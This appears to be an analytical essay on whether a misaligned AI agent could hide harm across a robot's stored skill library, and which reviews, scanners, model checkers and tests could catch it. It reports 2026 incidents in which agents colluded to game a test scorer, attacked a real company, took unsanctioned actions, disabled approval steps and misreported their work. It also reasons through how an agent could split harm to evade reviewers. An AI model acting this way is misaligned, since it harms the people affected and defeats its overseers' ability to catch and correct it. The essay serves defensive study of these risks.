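Rejecting a function for the wrong reason may achieve little in a skill library. Suppose a reviewer turns down `preheat` because it doesn't handle errors. The agent adds error handling and submits it again, the reviewer approves it, and the robot can still burn the towel. A reviewer who had identified the real problem would also have known to check the skills that put things on burners.

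More searching helps, but it also gives people more to read. Anthropic's Defending Code, software that organizes a model's security review, raised Opus 5.5's detection rate by 7.7 percentage points on the tasks it completed, at about ten times the cost. It found six of the vulnerabilities that all eight models had missed in ordinary review. The report for each one contained more than a dozen findings, so a developer would have had to pick out the important one. Even in ordinary review, each of the four best models listed the real flaw first in only about half of the cases.

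Yang and colleagues didn't measure how many of the other findings were false alarms. The flaws in their study were also accidental, and nobody had arranged the surrounding code to hide them. When researchers told a language model to plant flaws in code, other models caught some and missed others.

### The xz-utils backdoor

The best-known recent case of deliberately malicious code in widely used software is the backdoor in xz-utils, a set of free compression tools whose code many Linux systems depend on. In early 2024, versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 contained a backdoor that could let an attacker run commands on some machines through SSH, the standard way to log in to a computer remotely. These versions reached test and development releases of several Linux distributions, including Debian and Fedora, but mostly not the stable releases that ordinary servers run.

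Code review didn't expose the backdoor. Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, was measuring another program's performance when he noticed that SSH logins were using too much processor time and taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the problem to the backdoor and published his findings on March 29, 2024.

The person who added the backdoor had become one of the project's maintainers after about two years of contributions. An agent that writes a whole skill library is in a similar position, because a long record of useful skills gives people a reason to check the next one less closely.

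This case shows that malicious code can get into software that many people rely on and are free to inspect. One case can't show how often review fails, and the famous cases are mostly ones that got through, because a malicious change that a reviewer rejects right away rarely becomes news. It was partly luck that the backdoor slowed logins enough for someone to notice. A harmful combination of skills might not slow anything down. For example, `put_away_towel` would take the same time whether the burner was hot or cold.

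### More code than people can review

Every detection rate above applies only if someone reviews the code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for inclusion in a program, normally after a colleague has reviewed it.

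The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer was writing 2.09 times as many pull requests per month as in early 2025. That figure comes from the 564 developers active for at least three months.

Because the number of active developers also grew, the company's total rose to 3.1 times its earlier level. The number of people reviewing rose only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. The pull requests also got longer, and review changed considerably:

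| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median lines changed per pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Throughout the study, reviewers approved about half of all pull requests without commenting. They may have read the code carefully, but their approvals don't show whether they did. By the end, about four in five pull requests had no comment from a human reviewer.

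This was one company that didn't limit its engineers' use of AI tools, and other organizations may not follow the same path. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organizations that work on AI. About 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use had a human review, and the share was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with detectable AI use. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so it may depend more on who submits the code than on whether they used AI. In another sample of open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that developers closed most pull requests written jointly by people and AI without explicit review.

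At the company, the share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in code quality, but note that their measures miss some defects and incidents.

The same measures provide very little evidence about deliberately hidden harm. Developers undo a change after noticing something wrong with it, and underhanded code is written to keep them from noticing. If reviewers at this company had missed such code, the numbers could be exactly the same.

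## Would a misaligned agent hide harm in its skill library?

A misaligned agent that can write and run new code for every task has little reason to hide harm in stored skills. To burn a towel, it could write a task program that uses only primitives to put the towel on the hob and turn on the burner. It wouldn't have to plan weeks ahead, get three skills past a reviewer and rely on all three still being there when it needed them. SkillReact's control experiment fits this argument, since the models complied with a harmful request most often when the prompt contained no skills.

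I think the objection is correct for many current systems. Voyager runs each new function as soon as GPT-4 has written it, so a reviewer who read only the stored skills could not stop harmful new code from running. The library matters when something makes fresh code less useful to the agent than stored code.

### When stored skills are worth the trouble

An operator might run only skills that have passed review. The agent could still write task programs, but they could only call approved skills, in whatever order and with whatever arguments the agent chose. This sensible restriction means that any harm has to come from approved skills. The kitchen agent could no longer call `turn_on` directly, but it could call `preheat`. It could also submit a plainly harmful skill, but per-function review would probably catch it.

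Stored skills can also be useful to the agent if new skills get stricter review than the task programs that call them. An operator might reasonably review them this way because a skill may run for years and a task program only once. A person might spend twenty minutes on each new skill, while a quick automatic filter checks the task programs. The filter might stop a program that uses primitives to put a towel on a burner, but pass one that does the same thing with three calls to approved skills. The agent benefits only if the filter would stop openly harmful code. Otherwise, the agent can put the harm in the task program, and the original objection stands.

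Finally, other models may run the library later. The SEAR and Skill2Real results showed that operators can have good reasons to run one model's skills under another. Suppose an operator replaces a model because it misbehaved, but keeps its 200 skills because they work and new ones would be expensive. The old model's stored code would still run even though the model could no longer write task programs.

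But the agent that wrote the skills also loses control over when the harm happens. If the new model is benign, the towel burns only if ordinary chores happen to combine the three skills in a dangerous order.

An agent might also prefer stored skills because they make the harm look like an accident. A task program that burns a towel in two lines appears in the log next to the time of the fire, while a drop-off spot saved the day before looks like a bug. This matters only to an agent that expects an investigation and wants to stay in use afterwards.

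### How much has to go right

Even where the library matters, the plan is hard to carry out. Each part must do something useful to pass an acceptance test, and in a system like Skill2Real it must do so over repeated validation runs. Every part must then stay in the library and keep working until the agent needs it.

Suppose that a plan has four parts, and that each has a 90% chance of staying unchanged until then. If the chances are independent, all four parts stay unchanged with probability

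$$0.9^4 \approx 0.66$$

About a third of such plans would fail without anyone suspecting anything. If the library went through ten rounds of changes, and each part had the same 90% chance of surviving each round, the plan's probability of success would fall to $0.9^{40}$, or about 1.5%.

The independence assumption is doubtful. LRLL rewrites code that recurs across its stored programs, so it may well change related functions together. The chance that every part survives a single round unchanged could be anywhere from 0.6, if no two parts change in the same round, to 0.9, if they always change together. The plan also doesn't require the parts to stay unchanged. LRLL's rewrites are meant to keep old tasks working, so `reset_dropoff` could be given a new name and still choose the hob.

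The skills must also be in the agent's prompt when it writes a task program. Voyager puts only five stored skills into each prompt. If it drew them at random from a library of 200, three particular skills would appear together about once in 131,000 prompts. Voyager instead retrieves skills by their descriptions, which could make this more or less likely. For example, a request to cook dinner will probably retrieve `preheat` but not `put_away_towel`.

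The kitchen example is more likely than that, because the effect of `reset_dropoff` lasts. If that skill ran on Monday, only the other two have to appear together on Tuesday, which would happen about once in 1,990 prompts if skills were chosen at random. A retrieved skill can also call others that weren't in the prompt.

The hardest requirement may be continuity. A language model normally retains nothing from one session to the next except what the surrounding software provides. To finish a plan it began in an earlier session, the agent needs either notes or the same aims in both sessions, and it must understand the library well enough to recognize the opportunity. A model that is misaligned only in certain situations might write the first part of a plan and then not try to complete it in a later session.

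An agent could address some of these difficulties by noticing when a part is gone and writing a replacement the next time a task gives it an excuse. If it gets one such chance for each missing part, and replacements also work nine times in ten, each part is available with probability 0.99 and all four with probability 0.96. But each new submission gives the reviewer another chance to spot the plan, and a skill that keeps coming back after someone removes it is odd enough to ask about.

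A misaligned agent may also not need to plan in advance. In a large library, some harmful combinations will probably form by accident, and an agent that becomes misaligned later, or that replaces a well-behaved one, could search for them. The survival arithmetic doesn't apply to such an agent, because the parts it uses are already in the library. A reviewer therefore can't dismiss a harmful combination just because its author was trustworthy.

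### The agent picks the combination

Most of the statistics in this field are averages, and averages say little about someone who gets to choose. Let $p(c)$ be the probability that ordinary use leads to combination $c$, and $q(c)$ the probability that running $c$ causes harm. The average risk is

$$\bar r = \sum_c p(c)\,q(c)$$

This is Xie and colleagues' product of two probabilities, added up over all combinations. A misaligned agent that writes its own task programs has control over $p$. If $C$ is the set of combinations that it can get to run, the risk it poses can be as high as

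$$\max_{c \in C} q(c)$$

A library of 200 skills contains 1,313,400 possible triples. Suppose exactly one of them always starts a fire and the rest are harmless. If the robot ran triples at random, the risk per run would be less than one in a million, but an agent that knew which triple it was could start a fire on its first attempt.

Tests of typical use have the same limitation. If a robot cooks 1,000 ordinary dinners without a fire, and the dinners are independent, an operator can be 95% confident that the fire rate is below about 0.3%. That figure is useful for judging the risk of accidents, but it applies only to dinners like those in the test. A misaligned agent can wait for different conditions before causing harm. It may also behave well during the test because it recognizes that it is being tested.

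The detection rates for reviewers are averages too. In Yang and colleagues' study, there were 23 vulnerabilities that every model missed. A misaligned agent that understood what those 23 had in common would have no reason to write any other kind.

$C$ is still limited by the jobs people request, the objects in the room and whoever reads the task programs. The agent may also be wrong about which combination works or what the reviewer checks. The maximum is an upper bound, and a real agent could fall well short of it, but an operator can't use the average in its place. A proof that every skill preserves an invariant doesn't have this weakness.

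### What agents did in 2026

The incidents of 2026 give some evidence about whether current models are disposed to attempt anything like this. The most detailed evidence comes from July, when OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which agents have to exploit a specified vulnerability in a piece of software. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and many of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

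Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), three outside researchers, spent six days at OpenAI examining what had happened. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they count about 1,200 agents that used a shared message board and about 700 that joined the attack. The agents seem mainly to have wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined because they expected it to help the group's research into cheating and were generally inclined to help their peers.

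Separate runs can share an aim and divide up the work if they have somewhere to leave messages. One agent, stuck on an impossible task, gave its notes to a newer agent with the same task, which went on to direct hundreds of others. When Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to that newer agent. Some agents risked failing their own task by running experiments to get information for the rest. A skill library could also hold such messages, because it outlasts individual runs and later runs read its descriptions.

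In other ways the incident was very different from the plan in question. The agents discussed their aims openly on the board, in more than 70,000 messages and files, and they were trying to pass a test. Their main effort lasted a few days. They sometimes tried to falsify the record of their actions, but in the cases the investigators saw, the stated purpose was to deceive the scorer rather than a person.

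The agents also misjudged the checks they faced. They worked hard to evade one that, as far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never switched on, and by July 13 they still had no general way to fool the scorer. An agent hiding harm in a skill library would likewise have to guess what its reviewers look for. I don't find this very reassuring, because the same agents did break into a real company.

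The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also couldn't run new experiments on the main model involved.

In a related incident, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of the runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

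The institute also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, the model attempted supply-chain attacks against simulated maintainers of open-source software. A supply-chain attack puts malicious code into software that other people later install.

This result is the closest of these to the case where other models later run the library, because the attacker puts code where someone else will run it. It doesn't show that Astra would split the harmful part into innocent-looking pieces.

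In a different simulation, Astra behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Socket reports 34 serious flags for Astra across 54,218 tasks, or about one in 1,600, compared with 73 for Sol. In one flagged case, Astra scheduled an automation after enabling every available action and turning off the approval step for each one. This resembles a harmful skill in that it leaves behind a program that acts later with nobody checking. But a reviewer who saw those settings could easily have objected to them.

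As Socket points out, Astra's better behavior in the tested settings doesn't show that it will keep to its limits everywhere, so an operator shouldn't assume it will in a robot's skill library.

OpenAI held back its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did badly in testing. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had also become less likely to stop before finishing a task, and OpenAI finds it difficult to train for that persistence while keeping an agent within its limits.

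Inaccurate reports would be a particular problem in a skill library, because a false description can put the wrong skill in a program even when it isn't part of a plan. However, OpenAI's tests found the problem before release, which is some evidence that such a disposition can be measured.

Evaluations of multi-step sabotage, in which a model tries to complete a harmful task without being noticed, have given mixed results. Developers can also look for a plan in a model's written reasoning, but this is becoming less dependable. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* describes Astra as more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect safety restrictions, but with reasoning that is harder to monitor. A reviewer may therefore learn less from an agent's reasoning about why it wrote `reset_dropoff` than they would have with an earlier model.

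### Anthropic's case for "low" risk

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which reports on tests done before the model's release, is more reassuring. It rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. The model also got the best scores so far on Anthropic's automated behavioral audit, which covers thousands of simulated scenarios. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) adds that the model is much less likely than other recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse or outside its limits. The company had extended its alignment tests to longer tasks, impossible tasks and situations modeled on real incidents. Impossible tasks are a good addition, given how the Hugging Face attack began.

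For its reasons, the company refers to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. The argument there is a series of claims, and several of them bear on skill libraries:

- The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.
- The expected harm from misalignment that Anthropic already knows about is low.
- Severe misalignment that is pervasive and still unknown is very unlikely, judging by earlier models, the training process and the alignment assessment.
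- The expected harm from severe misalignment that appears only in some contexts, and is still unknown, is low.
- Safeguards are likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment inside Anthropic.

If these claims are right, they make a harmful plan spread over many sessions much less likely. Such a plan needs the ability to act covertly and aims that persist between sessions. An agent whose misalignment varied with context would often leave the plan unfinished, so the plan would probably require pervasive misalignment, which Anthropic considers very unlikely.

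Anthropic lists ways the claims could be wrong. Models may have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes, or may recognize more often that they are being tested. Their capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. Some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than expected.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published three weeks before the one for Opus 5.5, raised the rating from "very low" to "low". The company attributed the change to greater uncertainty after its models' behavior in cybersecurity evaluations.

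On October 20, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published an outside assessment for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, titled *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The commentator Zvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says they question the methodology but affirm that the risk is low. Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's own report, so it checks the argument more than the models. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions.

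The rating concerns only catastrophic harm, which is far more serious than a robot burning a towel or even a kitchen. A model could therefore deserve the rating and still be unsafe to leave alone with a hob. Anthropic is also more confident about safeguards for use inside the company than outside it. It considers catastrophic harm from outside use less likely to begin with, but only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Most households and laboratories with a robot would be outside users and would be responsible for their own monitoring.

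### Has a model already done this?

In the 2026 incidents, agents exceeded their limits, cooperated without permission and sometimes misreported what they did. None of the accounts describes a model spreading harm across its own stored skills, but this is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because the investigators were looking for other things.

The results of a transcript search depend heavily on what it looks for. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into real organizations' systems without authorization. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a group of transcripts in which the model also had internet access, including the fourth case. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that the first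 stage flagged, and found no further cases of similar or worse severity.

The search was very large, but its first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and `put_away_towel`, `reset_dropoff` and `preheat` contain no such signs.

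## Which checks on the library can find harmful combinations?

To find the kitchen fire before a real robot starts it, a reviewer needs a check that connects `reset_dropoff`, `put_away_towel` and `preheat`. A program can trace effects from one function to another, compare labels, or check a whole plan against written rules. A reviewer can also run skills together in a test. Each method can find the fire only if someone has already included information about towels and heat.

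### Following effects from function to function

Interprocedural analysis follows data and control across function boundaries. The analyzer first builds a call graph, which links each function to the functions it calls. It then summarizes what each function requires, reads and changes, starting with the functions that call only primitives. When it moves up to their callers, it uses these summaries in place of the called functions' code. If functions call each other in a circle, the analyzer recomputes their summaries until they stop changing.

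Suppose that the agent submits this task program:

```python
def make_dinner(towel):
    reset_dropoff()
    put_away_towel(towel)
    preheat("front_left", level=8)
```

The summaries of the three skills might be:

| Skill | Requires | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| `reset_dropoff` | Nothing | The saved spot becomes a flat, clear, cool surface, possibly a burner |
| `put_away_towel` | The saved spot isn't hot | The towel is now at the saved spot |
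| `preheat` | Nothing flammable is on the burner | The burner is hot |

After the first call, the saved spot may be the front left burner. After the second, the towel may be on that burner. The third call requires a burner with nothing flammable on it, so the analyzer reports a possible fault in `make_dinner`.

An analyzer can work out some of this table from the code, such as the fact that one skill writes `"dropoff"` and another reads it. It can't work out that towels burn or that `turn_on` heats a surface, so engineers would have to put those facts into the summaries of the primitives. This is manageable because there are few primitives, but the engineers have to think of fire as a hazard when they write the summaries.

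The three skills don't call one another, so the library's own call graph doesn't connect them. They become connected only when a task program calls all three. If the robot moves the drop-off spot on Monday and cooks on Tuesday, no single program calls all three, so the analyzer has to start Tuesday's analysis with every value that Monday's programs could have left behind.

Facebook has used a tool named Infer to run this kind of analysis on very large programs. Facebook's *Finding inter-procedural bugs at scale with Infer* (2017) gives an example from DuckDuckGo's code. One method can return a null pointer, a second uses a pointer without checking it, and a third calls both. A tool that examines each method in isolation would miss this fault unless programmers added notes about which values may be null. Infer also analyzes one method at a time, but it stores a summary of each and combines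 the summaries when it analyzes the caller.

Storing summaries also makes it practical to repeat the analysis after every change. *Building your own compositional static analyzer with Infer.AI* (Blackshear, Distefano and Villard, 2017) describes a design with a database of results, meant for millions of lines of code and 100,000 commits (saved changes) a week. According to Facebook, Infer checks every change to the company's mobile code. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* reports that Infer and a security tool, Zoncolan, run as bots during code review.

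One of these analyzers looks for data races, which are themselves harmful combinations. A data race occurs when two parts of a program use the same data at the same time and at least one of them changes it, so each part can be correct alone. Blackshear, Gorogiannis and colleagues (2018) report in *RacerD* that, in a little over a year of use, their race detector flagged over 2,500 issues that Facebook's developers fixed before release.

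RacerD is designed to report high-confidence faults, not to guarantee that none remain. That makes sense for busy developers but could be wrong for a skill library. The fault in `make_dinner` occurs only if a burner happens to be the nearest clear surface that day. A reviewer who wants to catch such faults has to accept more false alarms.

### A model that queries the program

A language model can also choose which related code to examine. In *Graph Is the Verifier*, Li and colleagues first studied 138 vulnerable functions and found that 99 needed evidence from outside the function. That evidence was in the code of a called function in 60% of the 99 cases, in callers' checks in 19%, in type definitions and global constants in 13%, and earlier in the data flow in 8%.

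They then trained a small open model to query a code property graph, which combines a program's syntax, execution order and data flow. The model can look up a function's callers, the functions it calls, or the path a value takes. Training rewarded it for a correct verdict, for naming the right type of flaw, and for citing the same points in the graph as a larger model. The last reward discourages guessing.

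On pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions, the trained model got both right 37.8% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7, which saw only the function, scored 27.3%. JitVul, an earlier agent that could also look up callers and called functions, scored 5.1%. Access to the rest of the program is therefore not enough, and a reviewing model also has to learn what to look for.

These pairs contain as many vulnerable functions as safe ones, while a real library would probably contain far more safe ones. When the researchers used 16 safe functions for every vulnerable one, the model still found two thirds of the vulnerable functions, but nearly nine in ten of the functions it flagged were safe.

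### Labels that move up the call graph

A simpler check keeps only capability labels instead of full summaries. Engineers label each primitive once, and a program works out the rest. If $P(f)$ is the set of labels on the primitives that function $f$ calls directly, its full set of labels is

$$L(f) = P(f) \cup \bigcup_{g \,\in\, \text{calls}(f)} L(g)$$

The program recomputes $L$ for a new or changed skill and for everything that calls it, directly or indirectly. It raises an alarm when $L(f)$ contains a forbidden combination.

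In the kitchen example, `save` could be labeled "changes a saved place", `place` "puts an object down", and `turn_on` "heats a surface". `make_dinner` would then have all three labels, and a rule against that combination would catch it. But the same rule would also stop a harmless program that chooses a new drop-off spot, puts a pan on a burner and boils potatoes. The labels don't record which object the robot put down, or whether `preheat` checks the burner first.

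SkillReact's labels also don't show whether one skill can affect another. *Scan Before You Install* (Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that looks for such connections. It draws an arrow from one skill to another if the first calls the second by name or writes a file or setting that the second reads. It also draws one if the agent learns from the first skill's output what the second should act on.

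Seven rules then search this graph for dangerous patterns. One looks for a path from a skill that reads sensitive data to a skill that sends data out. A path can have up to six arrows, so the search can find combinations of more than two skills. A language model suggests arrows that aren't evident from the code. Finally, a model examines each suspicious path and must quote evidence from the files for every step.

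Gandhi and colleagues tested the scanner on 1,325 sets of skills, most of them adapted from the cases that Xie and colleagues built to measure skill composition risk. They compared it with SkillsGuard, an existing scanner, and with a language model that read all the skills in a set together.

| Method | Risky sets found, of 668 | False alarms, of 657 safe sets |
|---|---|---|
| Gandhi and colleagues | 665 | 9 |
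| SkillsGuard with a language model, lenient setting | 663 | 214 |
| SkillsGuard with text patterns only | 551 | 71 |
| Language model reading the whole set | 657 | 362 |

The language model alone found nearly as many risky sets, but it also flagged more than half of the safe ones. The graph therefore helped mainly by ruling out false alarms.

The scanner's score of 665 out of 668 is probably higher than it would achieve elsewhere. Two of the scanner's seven rules describe almost exactly the patterns in the test cases, such as one skill that finds a target and another that changes it. Also, 401 of the 668 risky sets come from Xie and colleagues' security-review experiment, in which one skill was harmful by itself. On the other two groups of cases, the scanner still found 95.4% of the risky sets and wrongly flagged 2.4% of the safe ones.

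The researchers also ran the scanner on 1,587 skills from popular GitHub repositories, checking all of the roughly 1.26 million pairs. It reported two composite vulnerabilities, and the researchers confirmed both with test attacks. One combined a skill that retrieves old conversations with a different developer's skill that posts to the messaging service Slack. An instruction that an attacker had planted in an old conversation could lead the agent to post private information. The two skills share no files and don't call each other, so only the language model's suggested arrow connected them.

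The two findings are far fewer than the 50,000 or so risky pairs there would be here if SkillReact's estimate of 4% applied. Much of the gap probably comes from the definition, since Gandhi and colleagues required a path that an attacker could use, while SkillReact counted abilities that could be dangerous together. The collections of skills were also different, and nobody knows how many vulnerabilities the new scanner missed.

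Among the kitchen skills, the scanner could connect `reset_dropoff` with `put_away_towel` if someone configured it to treat `save` and `load` as using the same storage. The `preheat` skill shares no file or setting with either of them, and none of the seven rules mentions heat.

### Harm spread over several files

Malicious behavior can also be split across the files of a single skill package. *MALSKILLS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a package advertised as help with connection problems. Its instructions tell the agent to prepare a folder of diagnostic files. A settings file contains an upload address and a command that copies the user's cloud credentials into the folder. A script then uploads the folder. A reader could mistake each file for part of an ordinary troubleshooting tool.

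The MalSkills detector first lists sensitive operations in all the files, such as reading credentials or contacting a server. It then works out which data each operation uses and links operations that handle the same data. Finally, it uses fixed rules and a language model to search the resulting graph for malicious patterns. In this example, the important link is the folder that both the copy command and the upload use.

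On a test set of 200 real skills, MalSkills had an F1 score of 0.93 and flagged 5% of the benign ones. It then flagged 620 of 150,108 skills from seven public registries, and manual review confirmed 400 as malicious. Wrongly flagging 5% of that collection would have produced about 7,500 false alarms, so the benign skills in the test set were probably harder to classify than average. Wang and colleagues didn't review all the skills that MalSkills passed, so the number of malicious ones it missed is unknown.

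MalSkills examines one package at a time, and the same author normally wrote all the files in it. A self-written library also has one author, so a reviewer could reasonably analyze the whole library as a single package.

### What false alarms cost

*SkillSentry* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) shows that scanners with similar detection rates can have very different false alarm rates. On the SkillTrustBench benchmark, a Cisco scanner that uses a language model found 97% of the harmful skills, and SkillSentry found 96%. But the Cisco scanner also flagged 54% of the benign skills, compared with 4% for SkillSentry.

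In a library of 200 skills with one harmful skill, these rates would give about 107 false alarms with the Cisco scanner and eight with SkillSentry. At twenty minutes each, a reviewer would spend 36 hours on the Cisco scanner's false alarms and less than three on SkillSentry's. Someone clearing 107 false alarms would probably start to skim and might then dismiss the real one.

SkillSentry gets its low rate by running each skill in a simulated environment. It performs the same task with and without the skill and keeps the effects that appear only with it. It reports a violation if the advertised task didn't need one of those effects. A scanner that only reads code can't easily distinguish a necessary file access from an unnecessary one.

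A reviewer that only reads skills can also work well. On a second benchmark, MalSkillBench, one configuration of the language-model reviewer Skill Vetter scored slightly better overall than SkillSentry and flagged only 3.9% of benign skills. The same configuration flagged 49% of benign skills on SkillTrustBench, so operators should measure false alarms on their own library before relying on a published rate.

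SkillSentry tests skills individually, so it wouldn't find the kitchen fire. The comparison could be extended to combinations, though. Simulating the same evening with each of the eight possible subsets of the three skills could show that the fire occurs only when all three are present, provided the simulator models towels catching fire.

### Checking a whole plan against rules

Model checking examines every state that a model of a system can reach, and returns a counterexample if any of them breaks a rule. *VASO* (2026) applies this to the plans that a robot's skills produce. The rules use temporal logic, which can express statements about order and time. For a wheeled robot, one rule is

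$$G(\text{person seen} \rightarrow X\,\text{stop})$$

$G$ means "always" and $X$ means "in the next step", so the robot must stop in the step after it sees a person.

A language model writes each skill as a set of rules, instructions for the planner, and code that connects the terms in the rules to the robot's sensors and commands. A planner uses the skill to write a plan. VASO turns the plan into a series of states, one for each command, and labels each state with the terms that are true in it. The model checker NuSMV then checks the plan against the rules. If the plan breaks a rule, VASO turns the counterexample into written feedback and uses that feedback to revise the stored skill, which should improve later plans too.

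The experiments used a wheeled Jackal robot and a PX4 drone. *VASO* reports overall compliance with the rules of 97.2% after fewer than 100 training samples, and of 96.6% in a comparison with other planners. These figures are averages over rules, so the share of plans that followed every rule may be lower. The drone had six rules, and if every plan broke at most one, an average of 96.6% would mean that about one plan in five broke a rule. An operator could still refuse to run those plans, because the model checker identifies them.

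For the kitchen, the rule could be

$$G\,\neg(\text{towel on burner} \wedge \text{burner on})$$

The model checker would reject the plan in `make_dinner` if the states had the right labels. The state after `put_away_towel` must be labeled "towel on burner" if the saved spot is a burner. But the command mentions only a towel, so the labeling code has to keep track of the spot `reset_dropoff` saved. If the code only looks for the word "burner" in the command, it will label the state as safe, and the checker will prove that the plan follows the rule even though it burns the towel.

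A language model writes this labeling code and nobody verifies it, which *VASO* lists as a limitation. In its experiments, the automatic labels worked about as well as handwritten ones. That makes accidental errors less of a concern, but letting a possibly misaligned agent label its own skills would be a bad idea. VASO also assumes that skills run one after another, so it doesn't cover a skill that keeps running in the background.

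The rules can be wrong as well. Li and colleagues' survey of robot programs describes a test in which GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, translated planning problems from ordinary language into a formal one. A planner could solve 94.4% of the translations, but only 24.8% had the correct meaning. The survey also mentions a benchmark of factory control programs, some of which contained a logic bomb, hidden code that does harm when a certain condition occurs. These bombs kept the program from ever finishing, and a check of the obvious rule, about valve safety, would have missed them.

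### Testing combinations

Combinatorial testing can check a library without a model of the code. A tester lists the factors that can vary, such as whether a program calls a particular skill, and picks a small number of runs that cover many combinations at once. A set of tests has $t$-way coverage if, for any $t$ factors, every combination of their values occurs in at least one test.

Four tests are enough for two-way coverage of the kitchen skills:

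| Test | `reset_dropoff` | `put_away_towel` | `preheat` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No |

For any two skills, the table contains all four combinations of yes and no. No test runs all three skills together, so the robot passes every test but can still burn the towel. Three-way coverage requires all eight combinations, including the dangerous one. Even then, a tester who ran the three skills in only one order could easily miss the fire.

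Covering the orders takes fewer runs than one might expect. Suppose that each run calls all 200 skills in the library once, in random order. Any three skills appear in a given order with probability 1/6. There are 1,313,400 triples with six orders each, so the expected number of sequences still missing after $N$ runs is

$$7{,}880{,}400 \times \left(\frac{5}{6}\right)^N$$

This falls below one at $N = 88$, so some set of 88 runs misses nothing. At a minute per skill, those runs would take about twelve days of simulator time.

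But a run of 200 skills can miss a harmful combination, because another skill might move the towel, choose a new drop-off spot or turn off the burner before anything happens. For the towel to scorch, `preheat` also has to turn on the right burner. And the test needs a way to detect a scorched towel, which the usual test of task success doesn't include.

In the early 2000s, researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) studied failure records from several kinds of software, including medical devices and a web browser. One or two factors were enough to cause most of the failures, and none required more than six. Testers often cite this as a reason to stop at a small value of $t$.

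This argument works well for accidental failures. A failure that needs ten unusual conditions at once will hardly ever happen by chance, so it will rarely appear in a failure record, and an operator can usually tolerate the risk. But a misaligned agent chooses its combination and could use more skills at once than the tests cover. The NIST results therefore don't give a safe upper limit on the number of skills in a deliberate combination.

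### What to review again after a change

Any of these checks can go out of date when a skill changes. Suppose `reset_dropoff` originally excluded burners, and the agent later removes the exclusion so that the robot finds a free surface more often. A reviewer who looks only at the edited function sees a one-line change with a reasonable explanation. `put_away_towel` and `preheat` haven't changed, but the three skills together can now start a fire.

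An edit to a skill can affect other code by changing what the skill returns or does for its callers, or by changing how it uses state that other skills also use. This suggests that a change to one skill should reopen the review of its callers and of every skill that shares state with it. Here, those are `put_away_towel`, which reads the saved spot, and `preheat`, which changes the surface temperatures that `reset_dropoff` reads. The reviewer should read all three skills together, since reading them separately again would repeat the original mistake.

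If a reopened skill now behaves differently, the review moves on to its callers and to whatever shares its state. The review can stop where the summaries stay the same. The reviewer should also check the conditions on any function the edited skill calls, because the skill may now pass that function a value it can't handle.

The amount of work depends on how connected the library is. For a library of 200 skills, assume that:

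- the agent changes ten skills a week
- each skill has three direct or indirect callers and shares state with six other skills
- the reviewer spends 20 minutes on the changed skill and five on each reopened one

Each change then takes 65 minutes, and a week's changes take about eleven hours.

A popular skill takes longer to recheck. Reopening all 66 programs that imported the bowl-pinching skill in the SEAR study would take five and a half hours. The definition of shared state affects the workload even more. If "the kitchen" counts as one piece of state, almost every skill shares it, and each change reopens the other 199 skills, which takes about seventeen hours. The operator has to divide the scene into smaller parts, such as individual burners, saved places and whatever is in the gripper. If the division separates two things that affect each other, such as a space heater and the rail above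 it, the rule will miss that connection.

Only human reviewers need to be this selective. Gandhi and colleagues ran automatic code checks on 1,587 individual skills in 973 seconds. At that average speed, checking 200 skills would take about two minutes, so a program could recheck the whole library's code after every change. Having a language model read the instructions one skill at a time would add roughly half an hour.

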